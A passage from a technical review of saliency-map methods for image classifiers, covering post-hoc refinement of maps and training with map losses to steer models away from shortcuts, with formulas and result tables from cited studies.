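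SmoothGrad was among the most stable methods on ResNet-50 in the August study but the least stable in the workshop paper. Its random noise may be one reason. If a tester draws new noise for each altered picture, the map changes even when the network's response doesn't. Reusing the same noise removes that source of change. The August study fixed the random seed.

Chance can also give equivalent methods different ranks. Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and standard transformers use a different nonlinear function, so the two methods presumably produce the same map on the workshop paper's ImageNet transformer. Their insertion and deletion scores there are identical, but their average ranks are 8.67 and 8.33 because the infidelity and stability tests use random changes and gave slightly different results.

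## Can a map be steered to the relevant region after training?

If a map is noisy, coarse or highlights an area far from the object, researchers can change how they compute it without changing the classifier. Some methods use only the classifier's own calculations. Others add information about the outlines of objects in the picture, which can make a map look right even if the classifier relied on something else.

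### Choosing a less noisy path

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace some of the noise in Integrated Gradients maps to the straight line between the baseline and the picture. Partway along this line, the class score can be very sensitive to pixels that make no difference at either end. A function of two inputs shows the effect:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3 × x₁ × (1 − x₁) × x₂

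The second input has no effect when x₁ is 0 or 1. Yet between (0, 0) and (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½, because x₂ matters while x₁ is on its way. The guided version chooses its path step by step:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that differ from the actual picture, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the picture, and credit them with the resulting change in the score.
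4. Repeat until the whole picture has appeared.

In the example, x₂ moves first because its derivative is 0, so it gets no credit. Then x₁ moves and gets the full credit of 1. The scores still satisfy completeness, and the method uses no information about objects.

The path can stray far from the straight line, through images unlike the network's training images. To limit this, the researchers can add anchors, which are points where the path must return to the line. One anchor halfway changes the scores in the example to 0.625 and 0.375, closer to those from ordinary Integrated Gradients.

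The table shows results for two networks, one tested on ImageNet and one on Open Images, another collection of everyday photographs. The localisation score is the AUC measured against annotations. The softmax information curve (SIC) works like the insertion test but tracks the compressed file size of the partly restored picture instead of the number of pixels. Higher scores are better on both measures.

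| Method | ImageNet, localisation | ImageNet, SIC | Open Images, localisation | Open Images, SIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.667 | 0.499 | 0.572 | 0.694 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.738 | 0.516 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.714 | 0.546 | 0.639 | 0.701 |
| Guided, 40 anchors | 0.706 | 0.551 | 0.634 | 0.734 |

On Open Images, the guided path without anchors moved the maps towards the annotated objects, but the highlighted pixels did less to restore the prediction. On ImageNet, adding anchors lowered the localisation score and raised the SIC. Someone choosing the settings by localisation alone would have missed this trade-off. On photographs of the retina, the guided path without anchors scored 0.619 for localisation, below both ordinary Integrated Gradients (0.833) and an edge detector (0.643). With 20 anchors, the guided path scored 0.863.

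### Sharpening coarse maps

Grad-CAM and its relatives, known as class activation maps, are coarse because they usually come from the last convolutional layer. Earlier layers have up to 56 by 56 cells, but their maps are noisier and less specific to the class. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, combine the two. Their method, RefineCAM, computes a map at several layers, stretches each to the size of the picture and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

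refined map = map₁ × map₂ × … × map_N

The method uses only information from the classifier. A pixel keeps a high score only if every layer marks it, so the method can't recover a region that one of the maps leaves out.

To evaluate the result, the researchers designed a combined measure called ARCC:

ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

Coherency is the correlation between the saliency map and a second map computed from the image multiplied by the first map. Complexity is the average score in the map, so a map that marks little does well. The ROAD term compares the class probability after removing the least relevant pixels with the probability after removing the most relevant ones.

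The tests of ARCC used artificial pictures in which the relevant region is known. Each picture shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small. All six classes share the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds don't appear in training. The four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes, and a correct map should mark only the shape.

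The researchers ran ten attribution methods on these pictures and measured how closely each map matched the shape. ARCC agreed with this match better than the other measures. On FunnyBirds, it did about as well as ROAD. Average drop, a popular measure of how much the classifier's confidence falls when the picture is multiplied by its map, agreed least in both tests. On ImageNet, it even gave a good score to a map that was 0.5 at all but two pixels.

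The artificial pictures of shapes are a good test of whether a measure detects noise, but every faithful map of them is also plausible. None of the pictures contains a shortcut like the one in the paper's introduction, where a classifier recognises tumours in X-rays by a small cross at the bottom of the image. If a network used a large background, ARCC's complexity term would count against a map that correctly marked it.

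The next table gives ARCC before and after refinement, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Swin-Tiny is a transformer, and the other three networks are convolutional.

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
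| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Refinement helped in 13 of 20 cases, but it hurt Guided Grad-CAM on every network and four of the five methods on Swin-Tiny. The starting maps come from the shallowest layer, so the table doesn't show that refined maps beat the usual ones from the last layer.

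Part of the gain also comes from the measure, because multiplying scores between 0 and 1 makes most of them smaller, which improves the complexity term whether or not the map has become more accurate. The researchers also tried the geometric mean of the layers' maps, which ranks the pixels exactly as the product does and so should get the same ROAD score. But for Grad-CAM++, ARCC was 0.57 with the geometric mean and 0.63 with the product. Testing RefineCAM on the artificial shapes would avoid this problem, but the paper reports only the ImageNet results.

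### Pooling scores over segments

An earlier method by some of the researchers behind the guided path uses the edges in the picture. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, observed that Integrated Gradients can give a single important pixel a score of zero, while the total for a larger region is more reliable. XRAI therefore ranks regions:

1. Divide the picture into segments of similar colour, six times over, from fine to coarse. Widen each segment by 5 pixels so that it includes its own edges.
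2. Compute Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline, so that neither dark nor bright pixels automatically score zero.
3. Select the segment with the highest score per pixel, then keep adding segments by the same rule until they cover the picture.

XRAI's map is the order in which it adds segments. On ResNet-50, XRAI had an SIC score of 0.749, compared with 0.575 for Integrated Gradients and 0.760 for Grad-CAM. It was therefore no better than Grad-CAM at restoring the prediction, but it matched the objects' outlines much better, with a localisation AUC of 0.836 compared with 0.742. Some of its SIC gain over Integrated Gradients may come from the metric's use of file size, since a connected region compresses better than scattered pixels.

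*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) tests the regions on the classifier directly. The software merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger and larger regions, which form a tree. Starting from the whole picture, it repeatedly splits the region with the highest score, which is an approximate Shapley value. With the same number of classifier runs, this did better on average than dividing the picture into rectangles, both in matching annotations and in deletion and insertion tests.

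Twenty people also ranked four maps by how well each helped them understand a prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings and Grad-CAM in 33%. The participants could not know what the network had based its predictions on, so the rankings are evidence of plausibility.

### Segments from another model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, can outline whole objects and their parts. In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) hide random sets of the regions SAM outlines in an image and record the classifier's outputs. They then train a small substitute network to reproduce those outputs for that image, and use it to estimate a Shapley value for each region. They report better deletion and insertion scores than common methods based on pixels or colour segments.

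This method cannot score anything smaller than a mask. If the classifier uses only a dog's ear and SAM outlines the dog in one piece, the map highlights the whole dog. *Less is More* (2025), which looks for a small set of regions that support the prediction, found noticeable differences in faithfulness between SAM's masks and colour segments, and suggests that finer masks could improve the results. Averaging an existing map over segments can also hide evidence, because positive and negative scores within a segment cancel out, as *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes.

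*SAM-Sode* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using human annotations. It explains an object detector that finds bacteria against a background of electronic circuits. Each high-scoring point in an Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM map prompts SAM 3, a later version of SAM, to draw a mask. The software keeps the point only if the mask fits the annotated box well enough and contrasts with the rest of the box.

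The resulting maps follow the bacteria closely, and the researchers describe the deleted points as noise and false signals. They support this with example maps but don't test whether the detector used those points. If it had relied on the circuits, the filter would have deleted the points that showed this. The filter also needs the annotated box, which doesn't exist for a new picture.

### Learning to rank regions

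A second network can also learn to produce the map. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train such a network, called AHA, to get good deletion and insertion scores. These scores depend on the order of the regions, and an order changes in jumps, so ordinary training can't improve it gradually. The researchers replace the sorting with a smooth approximation:

1. AHA outputs a map for a picture and a class. The software averages it over a grid of between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 regions.
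2. It compares each region's score aᵢ with evenly spaced target values pⱼ, one for each rank, using −(aᵢ − pⱼ)². After adding some random noise, it turns these numbers into a table P in which every row and column adds up to 1. Each entry shows how strongly a region belongs at a rank.
3. Adding up the first k rows of P gives a soft mask of the top k regions.
4. The classifier processes the picture with the mask removed and with only the mask inserted. Training lowers the first class probability and raises the second, at 16 values of k.

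Training AHA doesn't change the classifier. AHA builds on DINOv3, a large, separately trained vision model that already represents in detail what objects look like. Training AHA for the transformer ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. A few extra training steps on a single picture can also refine the map for that picture.

The table compares AHA with two slower methods. TIS removes random sets of patches, and MDA searches for the best order of patches in each picture. The ROAD column gives the gap between the results of removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first, measured on a smaller set of pictures.

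| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ROAD (higher is better) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.543 | 1.2 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.498 | 13.6 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.555 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | – | 0.55 |

AHA should do well on two of the scores because it is trained on them. Its ROAD result is more informative, though ROAD also removes pixels and favours connected regions. The researchers also report that AHA matches object outlines on another transformer, ViT-B/32, with an IoU of 0.667, compared with 0.586 for TIS and 0.702 for MDA. They take this as a sign that the maps aren't an artefact of the training objective, but DINOv3 could supply the outlines whichever parts of the image the classifier uses.

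Little of a map may be specific to the classifier it explains. In one experiment, Schinagl and colleagues used the AHA network trained for ViT-B/32 to explain ViT-B/16. On correctly classified pictures, the difference between its insertion and deletion scores was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for the AHA network trained for ViT-B/16 and 0.624 for MDA, which had worked on ViT-B/16 directly. They suggest that the two classifiers rely on similar parts of the objects. Another possibility is that these tests give high scores to any map that marks the object neatly.

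### Where does the outline come from?

Kapishnikov and colleagues defend XRAI by arguing that it only pools Integrated Gradients scores within image regions, so it depends on the classifier if those scores do. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the scores for "cat" had a positive sum over the cat and a negative sum over the dog. Pooling preserves this difference, and in a photograph of a wolf in snow it can't move scores from the snow to the wolf.

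XRAI can still change what a user sees. Suppose a wolf fills 15% of a picture and snow fills the rest. Integrated Gradients correctly gives the wolf 20% of the credit and the snow 80%, spread evenly over each. The wolf then has 1.33 times the average credit per pixel and the snow 0.94 times, so XRAI selects the wolf first. It gives every pixel in the wolf the same rank, even if the network used only the ears. The segments make the map follow the picture's edges even though the scores depend on the classifier, as with LIME and KernelSHAP in the randomisation tests.

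Pictures in which the classifier uses the object can't settle the matter, because a faithful map and a map drawn to outlines would both mark the object. One of the ShapBPT experiments has this limitation. It replaces the network with a formula that returns the visible share of the object G:

v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Rashid and colleagues call this test fully unbiased. In another experiment, they describe other methods' maps of a transformer as confused because the maps give much weight to the background, but they don't test whether the transformer used the background. They acknowledge that a network may not rely on the annotated object, but argue that this affects all methods equally. It doesn't, because a method that favours objects gains an advantage whenever the network relies on the background.

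A better test needs a model that is known to rely on the background. Replacing G with the background in the formula would create one, and a faithful map should mark everything except the object. ShapBPT might well pass, since it measures the model's response to each region. Domeniconi and colleagues' artificial pictures would allow the same test with a real network. Each class would have its own kind of background, with shapes placed on top at random. After confirming that the predictions follow the backgrounds, researchers could compare the maps before and after steering. If steering shifts more of the map's score onto the shape, it has introduced the error.

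Schinagl and colleagues come closest to such a test. They added a white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and trained ViT-B/16 further, until it recognised all the sunglasses pictures with the circle. AHA, which they had trained for the original classifier, first marked the usual features of the class. The map moved to the circle only after refinement steps that used the altered classifier.

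The first map could hardly have shown the circle, because once AHA is trained, the classifier affects an unrefined map only by determining which class to explain. Scrambling the classifier's weights would not change the map for a given class, so an unrefined map fails the randomisation test unless AHA is retrained. The refinement result is more encouraging because the classifier's responses can override what AHA has learned about objects, at least in the paper's examples. But a white circle is compact and clearly outlined, like the objects AHA tends to highlight. Snow or a colour tint across the whole picture would be a harder test.

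## How is a model trained to base its map on the relevant region?

Redrawing a map along an object's outline leaves the classifier unchanged. If it recognises wolves by the snow, it will go on doing so. Guidance changes the classifier itself by making the map part of what training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + λ × map loss

The map loss is high when the map doesn't fit the region annotation, and the weight λ sets the balance between this loss and the classification loss. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large λ can produce a network whose maps fit the annotations but which no longer classifies well. The network needs the annotations only during training. A separate test is needed to check whether the trained network relies on the annotated region, because its map can highlight that region even if it doesn't.

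### Penalising irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, marked the pixels that a network should ignore and penalised its gradient there. Let Aᵢ be 1 for a pixel that shouldn't matter and 0 for any other. The map loss for one picture is then

Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability of class k. The researchers decided against requiring large gradients on the relevant pixels. A relevant pixel's gradient is often small when the network is already sure of its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large it ought to be. They also kept the irrelevant pixels in the pictures instead of deleting them, because annotations can be wrong.

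Their first test used artificial pictures of 5 by 5 pixels that either of two rules could classify equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A small network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took annotations for about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some annotated pictures.

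In another test, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in one corner of each MNIST digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% on ordinary test digits. They report that their penalty overcame the problem.

The method can also be used to look for shortcuts without annotations. The researchers train a network, mark the pixels where its gradient is largest, and train a new network with a penalty on large gradients at those pixels. On the 5-by-5 pictures, the new network learned the top-row rule. When they penalised both rules, the next network did no better than guessing. A specialist could then compare the networks' maps and choose the network whose predictions have the best basis.

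### Making a model use the picture

A penalty on irrelevant pixels doesn't help if the shortcut doesn't depend on the picture. A model that answers questions about photographs can learn to say "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of bananas. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) therefore trained such a model to be sensitive to the regions that people had found useful. The human data came from an earlier study, in which participants sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. The data covered 40,554 pairs of pictures and questions, about 6% of the dataset.

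The model works with a set of candidate regions in each picture. The researchers scored every region by how much human attention it had received:

human score = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in and E_out are the average attention inside and outside the region. The model's own score for a region is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. Because the two scales aren't comparable, the map loss uses only pairs of regions that people and the model rank in opposite orders. Each such pair adds the gap between the model's two scores. If the human scores are 0.9 and 0.4 and the model's are 2 and 5, the pair adds 3.

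The test questions came from VQA-CP, a dataset in which the usual answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport…" might be tennis in training and volleyball in testing. The guided model answered 46.73% correctly, about 7 percentage points more than the same model without guidance. An earlier method for reducing language bias, which used no human attention data, reached 41.17% with the same kind of model.

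For comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients. Earlier work had found that such training makes attention more like people's, but here it did not reduce the language bias. Attention only controls what the later layers receive, and those layers can still make little use of it. The gradient depends on the whole computation from the region to the answer. Therefore, if a map leaves out part of the model, a map loss can produce the desired map without changing the decision.

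Fel and colleagues (2022) also aimed to match networks to people, but in ordinary object recognition, in *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*.

### Four map losses on four cells

By 2023, researchers had proposed many map losses but had tested them on different and often very simple data. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four of them. Let Mᵢ be 1 inside the annotated box and 0 outside it, and let ŝᵢ be the map's score divided by the largest absolute score in the map. The L1 and cross-entropy losses set negative scores to zero before this division.

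- Energy loss: −EPG, where EPG is the share of positive attribution inside the box
- L1 loss: the average of |Mᵢ − ŝᵢ| over all pixels
- Per-pixel cross-entropy: the average of −log ŝᵢ over the pixels in the box
- RRR*: the sum of (1 − Mᵢ) × ŝᵢ² over all pixels

RRR* extends the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* to any differentiable map. Dividing by the largest score also prevents a network from lowering the penalty by shrinking the whole map.

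The table compares five maps for an example image with only four cells. The box surrounds the first two cells, so M = (1, 1, 0, 0). Higher is better for EPG, and lower is better for the other three measures.

| Map | EPG | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | infinite | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
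| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.2, −0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The map (1, 0, 0, 0) lies entirely inside the box, so EPG and RRR* are perfect. L1 is no better than for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), because emptying the second cell raises the loss as much as clearing the third lowers it. Cross-entropy is infinite because one cell in the box has a score of zero. L1 and cross-entropy are lowest only when the map fills the whole box evenly. A box around a bird usually has sky in its corners, so these losses push the network to use the sky as well.

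Cross-entropy has no term for the area outside the box. A map that is uniform over the whole picture therefore gets a perfect value.

The last map shows a weakness of the Energy loss, which ignores negative scores. The map's third cell counts against the class, but the EPG is still 1. In principle, a network could keep a shortcut by treating water as evidence against "landbird" instead of as evidence for "waterbird", which RRR* would penalise.

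### Guidance on everyday photographs

Rao and colleagues tested the losses on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, two collections of photographs that often show several objects. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and guided them with boxes while fine-tuning them on the new photographs. At each step they guided the map for only one randomly chosen object class per picture, because every further map would need another backward pass. They tried three values of λ and, for each set-up, kept every model that no other model beat on EPG, IoU and F1, a measure of classification that combines precision and recall.

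The Energy loss gave the best balance of EPG and F1 on both collections, and L1 nearly always gave the best balance of IoU and F1. These results partly reflect how closely each loss resembles the measure it did best on. A more informative comparison uses the exact object outlines that come with some of the VOC test photographs, which weren't used in training. Networks trained with the Energy loss placed a larger share of the attribution inside the boxes on the object itself than networks trained with L1.

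The Energy loss also worked with loosely drawn boxes. When the researchers enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, its results hardly changed, while those for L1 became markedly worse. Judging from the four-cell example, L1 probably did worse because a larger box gave it more background to fill.

Annotating 10% of the VOC training photographs worked about as well as annotating all of them. With boxes for 25 photographs, 1% of the training set, the largest gain in EPG was 23.0 percentage points, with a 0.3-point drop in F1. The largest gain in IoU was 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1.

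Classification performance (F1) generally fell as localisation improved, though a few models improved on both, including one that gained 7.2 points in EPG and 1.4 in F1. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs resemble the training photographs. If bicycles usually appear with people, the people remain a useful cue at test time, but a guided network has to do without it.

Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, found no such loss in classification performance. They used a map equivalent to gradient times input, guided the maps for all classes at once, and trained them with exact outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012. A ResNet-50's F1 was 81.6% before guidance and between 80.8% and 82.2% after guidance with 100 to 1,464 outlined photographs. The maps also became good enough to segment pictures. With only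 20 outlined photographs, one per class, the maps reached an average IoU of 39.8%, compared with 25.9% for a standard segmentation network with the same first half.

They suggest that the two losses in their method work in the same direction. Apart from biases, the scores in this kind of map add up to the class score. If a picture contains no cat, lowering the "cat" map everywhere also lowers the "cat" score, which reduces the classification loss as well. This remains a hypothesis, and the two studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle it.

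Guidance can raise accuracy instead of lowering it when the test pictures differ from the training pictures. Rao and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds-100, an artificial collection whose training pictures always show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. In the test pictures, both kinds of bird are equally likely to appear on either background. They used B-cos networks, which have built-in maps, and provided boxes for 1% of the training pictures. In the "bird task", they guided the network towards the box. In the "background task", the correct answer was the background, and they guided the network towards everything outside the box. The table shows the average accuracy over four runs.

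| Training | Bird task, waterbirds on land | Bird task, all pictures | Background task, waterbirds on land | Background task, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

Both tasks use the same training labels, since bird and background always match in training, and only the guided region differs. For waterbirds on land, the unguided results of 43.4% and 56.6% add up to 100% because they come from scoring the same answers against the bird and against the background. Without guidance, the model classified 43.4% of these images as "water". Energy guidance towards the bird raised this to 56.1%, and guidance towards the background lowered it to 37.2%.

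Yet 56.1% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the background probably still misled the guided network often. The L1 result in the background task is also uncertain, because it varied by about 5 points between runs.

### The cost of training on a map

Ordinary training needs the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A map made from gradients already contains derivatives with respect to the pixels, so a loss on that map needs derivatives of derivatives, or second-order gradients. A network with one input and two weights shows how this works:

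f(x) = w₂ × ReLU(w₁ × x)

While the ReLU is active, the gradient ∂f/∂x is w₁w₂. If x is irrelevant, the penalty is (w₁w₂)², and its derivative with respect to w₁ is 2w₁w₂². Training therefore shrinks the weights along the path from the irrelevant pixel to the score. Guidance works because it uses the mixed derivative, with respect to a pixel and a weight, which can be nonzero even though the second derivative with respect to x alone is zero everywhere between the corners of a ReLU network.

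To compute the derivatives of the map loss, the software runs the backward pass that produces the map and then backpropagates through that pass too. Yu and colleagues show that for gradient times input, the backward pass is a kind of network with the same weights as the classifier and the same ReLUs switched on. A ReLU switches on or off in a single step, and the slope on either side of that step is zero. The map loss can therefore adjust the weights along active paths, but its derivatives contain no information about which units should switch on or off.

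Guiding some kinds of map takes much more computation. Integrated Gradients needs many gradients for each picture, so Rao and colleagues guided it only on X-DNNs, a type of network for which a single backward pass gives the exact map. They also saved time by guiding B-cos networks at an intermediate layer, which avoids computing gradients all the way back to the pixels. At one such layer, training was 1.7 times as fast as when guiding at the input, and the maps at the input improved about as much.

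### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs at the same time. If a map loss combined all the boxes, a map for the fluid would look correct even if it marked the heart. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, avoided this by computing a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality and comparing it only with that abnormality's boxes. They scale each map to run from 0 to 1, keep the cells with a score of at least 0.5, and calculate

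map loss = 1 − (total score of the kept cells inside the boxes) / (total score of all kept cells)

Like the Energy loss, this loss doesn't require the map to fill the box, which would spread the map over healthy tissue. The loss is averaged within each abnormality and then across abnormalities, so that common abnormalities don't dominate.

Because of the threshold, the loss can be 0 even when most of the map's total score lies outside the box. For example, if a map has one cell with a score of 1 inside the box and 20 cells with scores of 0.4 outside it, the loss is 0, although only a ninth of the total lies inside. The researchers therefore also report the share of the total score inside the boxes, and this share rose too.

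They trained four networks on 12,000 X-rays from the VinDr-CXR collection, in which radiologists marked 14 kinds of abnormality, and tested them on 1,500 others. ViT-B/32 is a transformer with larger patches than ViT-B/16.

| Network | Share inside boxes, no guidance | Share, λ = 0.1 | Share, λ = 1 | F1, no guidance | F1, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
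| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Most of the improvement came at the smallest weight that Faruqui and Dubey tried. The gains in localisation are far too large to be accidental, but the effect on classification is unclear. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, and F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04 among the guided versions of a single network. The differences between guided and unguided networks in the table are no larger than that.

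Training and testing both used Grad-CAM maps, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the result shows that the maps moved into the boxes but doesn't establish what caused the predictions. Each cell in the last layers also draws on a large part of the picture, so a cell inside a box may contain information from outside it. For the three transformers, training treated Grad-CAM's weights αₖ as constants to avoid second-order gradients, so the map loss could change the feature maps but not the weight given to each. Only EfficientNet-B1 was trained with the full calculation, including second-order gradients.

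Guidance helped least when a box was much smaller than a single Grad-CAM cell. In one example, Swin-B's map for an enlarged heart also marked the black border that the software had added to make the X-ray square.

### Masks without human annotators

Drawing boxes takes time, and on X-rays a radiologist has to draw them. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, replace the annotator with two other models. A language model lists features typical of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A segmentation model then outlines each feature it finds in a picture, and the outlines together form the mask. The researchers discard features that rarely appear in pictures of the class.

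They compute the map with a version of relevance propagation for transformers and scale its scores sᵢ to lie between 0 and 1. Their map loss has two terms:

0.5 × average of −log sᵢ inside the mask + 1.2 × average of −log(1 − sᵢ) outside it

The term for the inside of the relevant region is the cross-entropy from the four-cell example, and the other term adds the missing penalty for the outside. The classification loss uses the class that the network currently predicts instead of the true label, which helps keep the network's predictions from changing.

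Fine-tuning used only 1,500 ImageNet photographs, three for each of 500 classes. The tests included ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary ImageNet networks tend to misclassify, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. In one experiment, the researchers compared their masks with outlines of the whole object. The table shows the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B.

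| Masks used in training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Whole object | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Typical features | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% | 46.8% |

The feature masks did best on every test, but whole-object outlines gave most of the same gain on the three harder ones. The clearest advantage of the feature masks is that they didn't lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

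The gain on ImageNet-A depended on discouraging the model from using the background. Removing the loss term that does this lowered accuracy from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the term that encourages the map to fill the mask left it unchanged. Removing the classification loss lowered accuracy to 18.0%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and sculptures, the mask-filling term mattered more.

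Guidance also improved accuracy on classes left out of the fine-tuning. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 percentage points for the 500 classes in the fine-tuning set and by 8.0 points for the others. The networks apparently learned something general about backgrounds rather than new facts about each class.

Every table shows an improvement, but its size is uncertain because the tables report different accuracies for the same model. The guided ViT-B scores 27.8%, 26.1% or 24.1% on ImageNet-A, depending on the table, and 54.3% or 42.3% on ObjectNet. In the main table, four quite different networks also score within 0.4 points of one another on each of these tests.

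Automatic masks also rely on a language model to determine what is relevant. Elisha and colleagues mention water as useful evidence for a duck, but in Waterbirds-100, water is the shortcut that guidance is supposed to remove. No segmentation model can determine whether water is relevant, because that depends on where people will use the classifier.

### Networks with built-in maps

Guidance can only be as good as the map it acts on. Some researchers therefore design networks whose map is part of the calculation. A B-cos network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the input values, with weights that depend on the picture:

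f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × xᵢ

The map shows the terms of this sum, so its values add up exactly to the score. When Rao and colleagues guided maps at the pixel level on VOC, a B-cos network reached an EPG of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%. The highest EPG for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.8%, with an F1 of 69.0%.

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, make the map a separate step before the decision. For each disease, a generator network produces a map of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of the disease. The generator trains against a second network, which tries to tell the changed X-rays from real ones without the disease. A simple linear classifier then sees only a reduced version of the map:

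probability of the disease = σ(Σ wᵢⱼ × map(i, j))

where σ converts the sum into a probability. An X-ray with the disease needs large changes, and one without it needs almost none.

The researchers guided this network with a form of the Energy loss that uses absolute scores. Only 880 of the 108,948 X-rays in the ChestX-ray8 collection have boxes, so for an X-ray without one, they used the combined area of the boxes for the same disease in other patients. Organs lie in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so this area indicates where a disease usually occurs, but not where a particular patient has it. Two of the diseases had no boxes, so for these the researchers used a central square that covered 88% of the picture.

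The next table shows the share of each map inside the true annotations before and after guidance. The last column shows how well Attri-Net classified the X-rays, measured by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it.

| Dataset | B-cos, share inside | Attri-Net, share inside | Attri-Net, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.259 → 0.279 | 0.207 → 0.400 | 0.873 → 0.848 |
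| ChestX-ray8 | 0.235 → 0.247 | 0.158 → 0.327 | 0.779 → 0.774 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.089 → 0.075 | 0.075 → 0.156 | 0.789 → 0.773 |

VinDr-CXR has boxes for each patient. Guiding Attri-Net with these raised its share to 0.204 and gave a classification score of 0.782, so more precise annotation improved both. Guidance had little effect on the B-cos network, in contrast to the results on everyday photographs, and the reason is unclear.

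To test guidance against a known shortcut, Sun and colleagues added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. Attri-Net learns an average map for each disease. Without guidance, 74.7% of the pixels in the text were among the top tenth of the map for enlarged heart. Guidance towards the centre of the X-ray reduced this to 0.2%.

The linear classifier can't use anything missing from the map, so this map is stronger evidence than a Grad-CAM map would be. But the generator still receives the whole X-ray, so text in the corner could in principle cause it to draw larger changes on the heart. Comparing the predictions with and without the text could rule this out.

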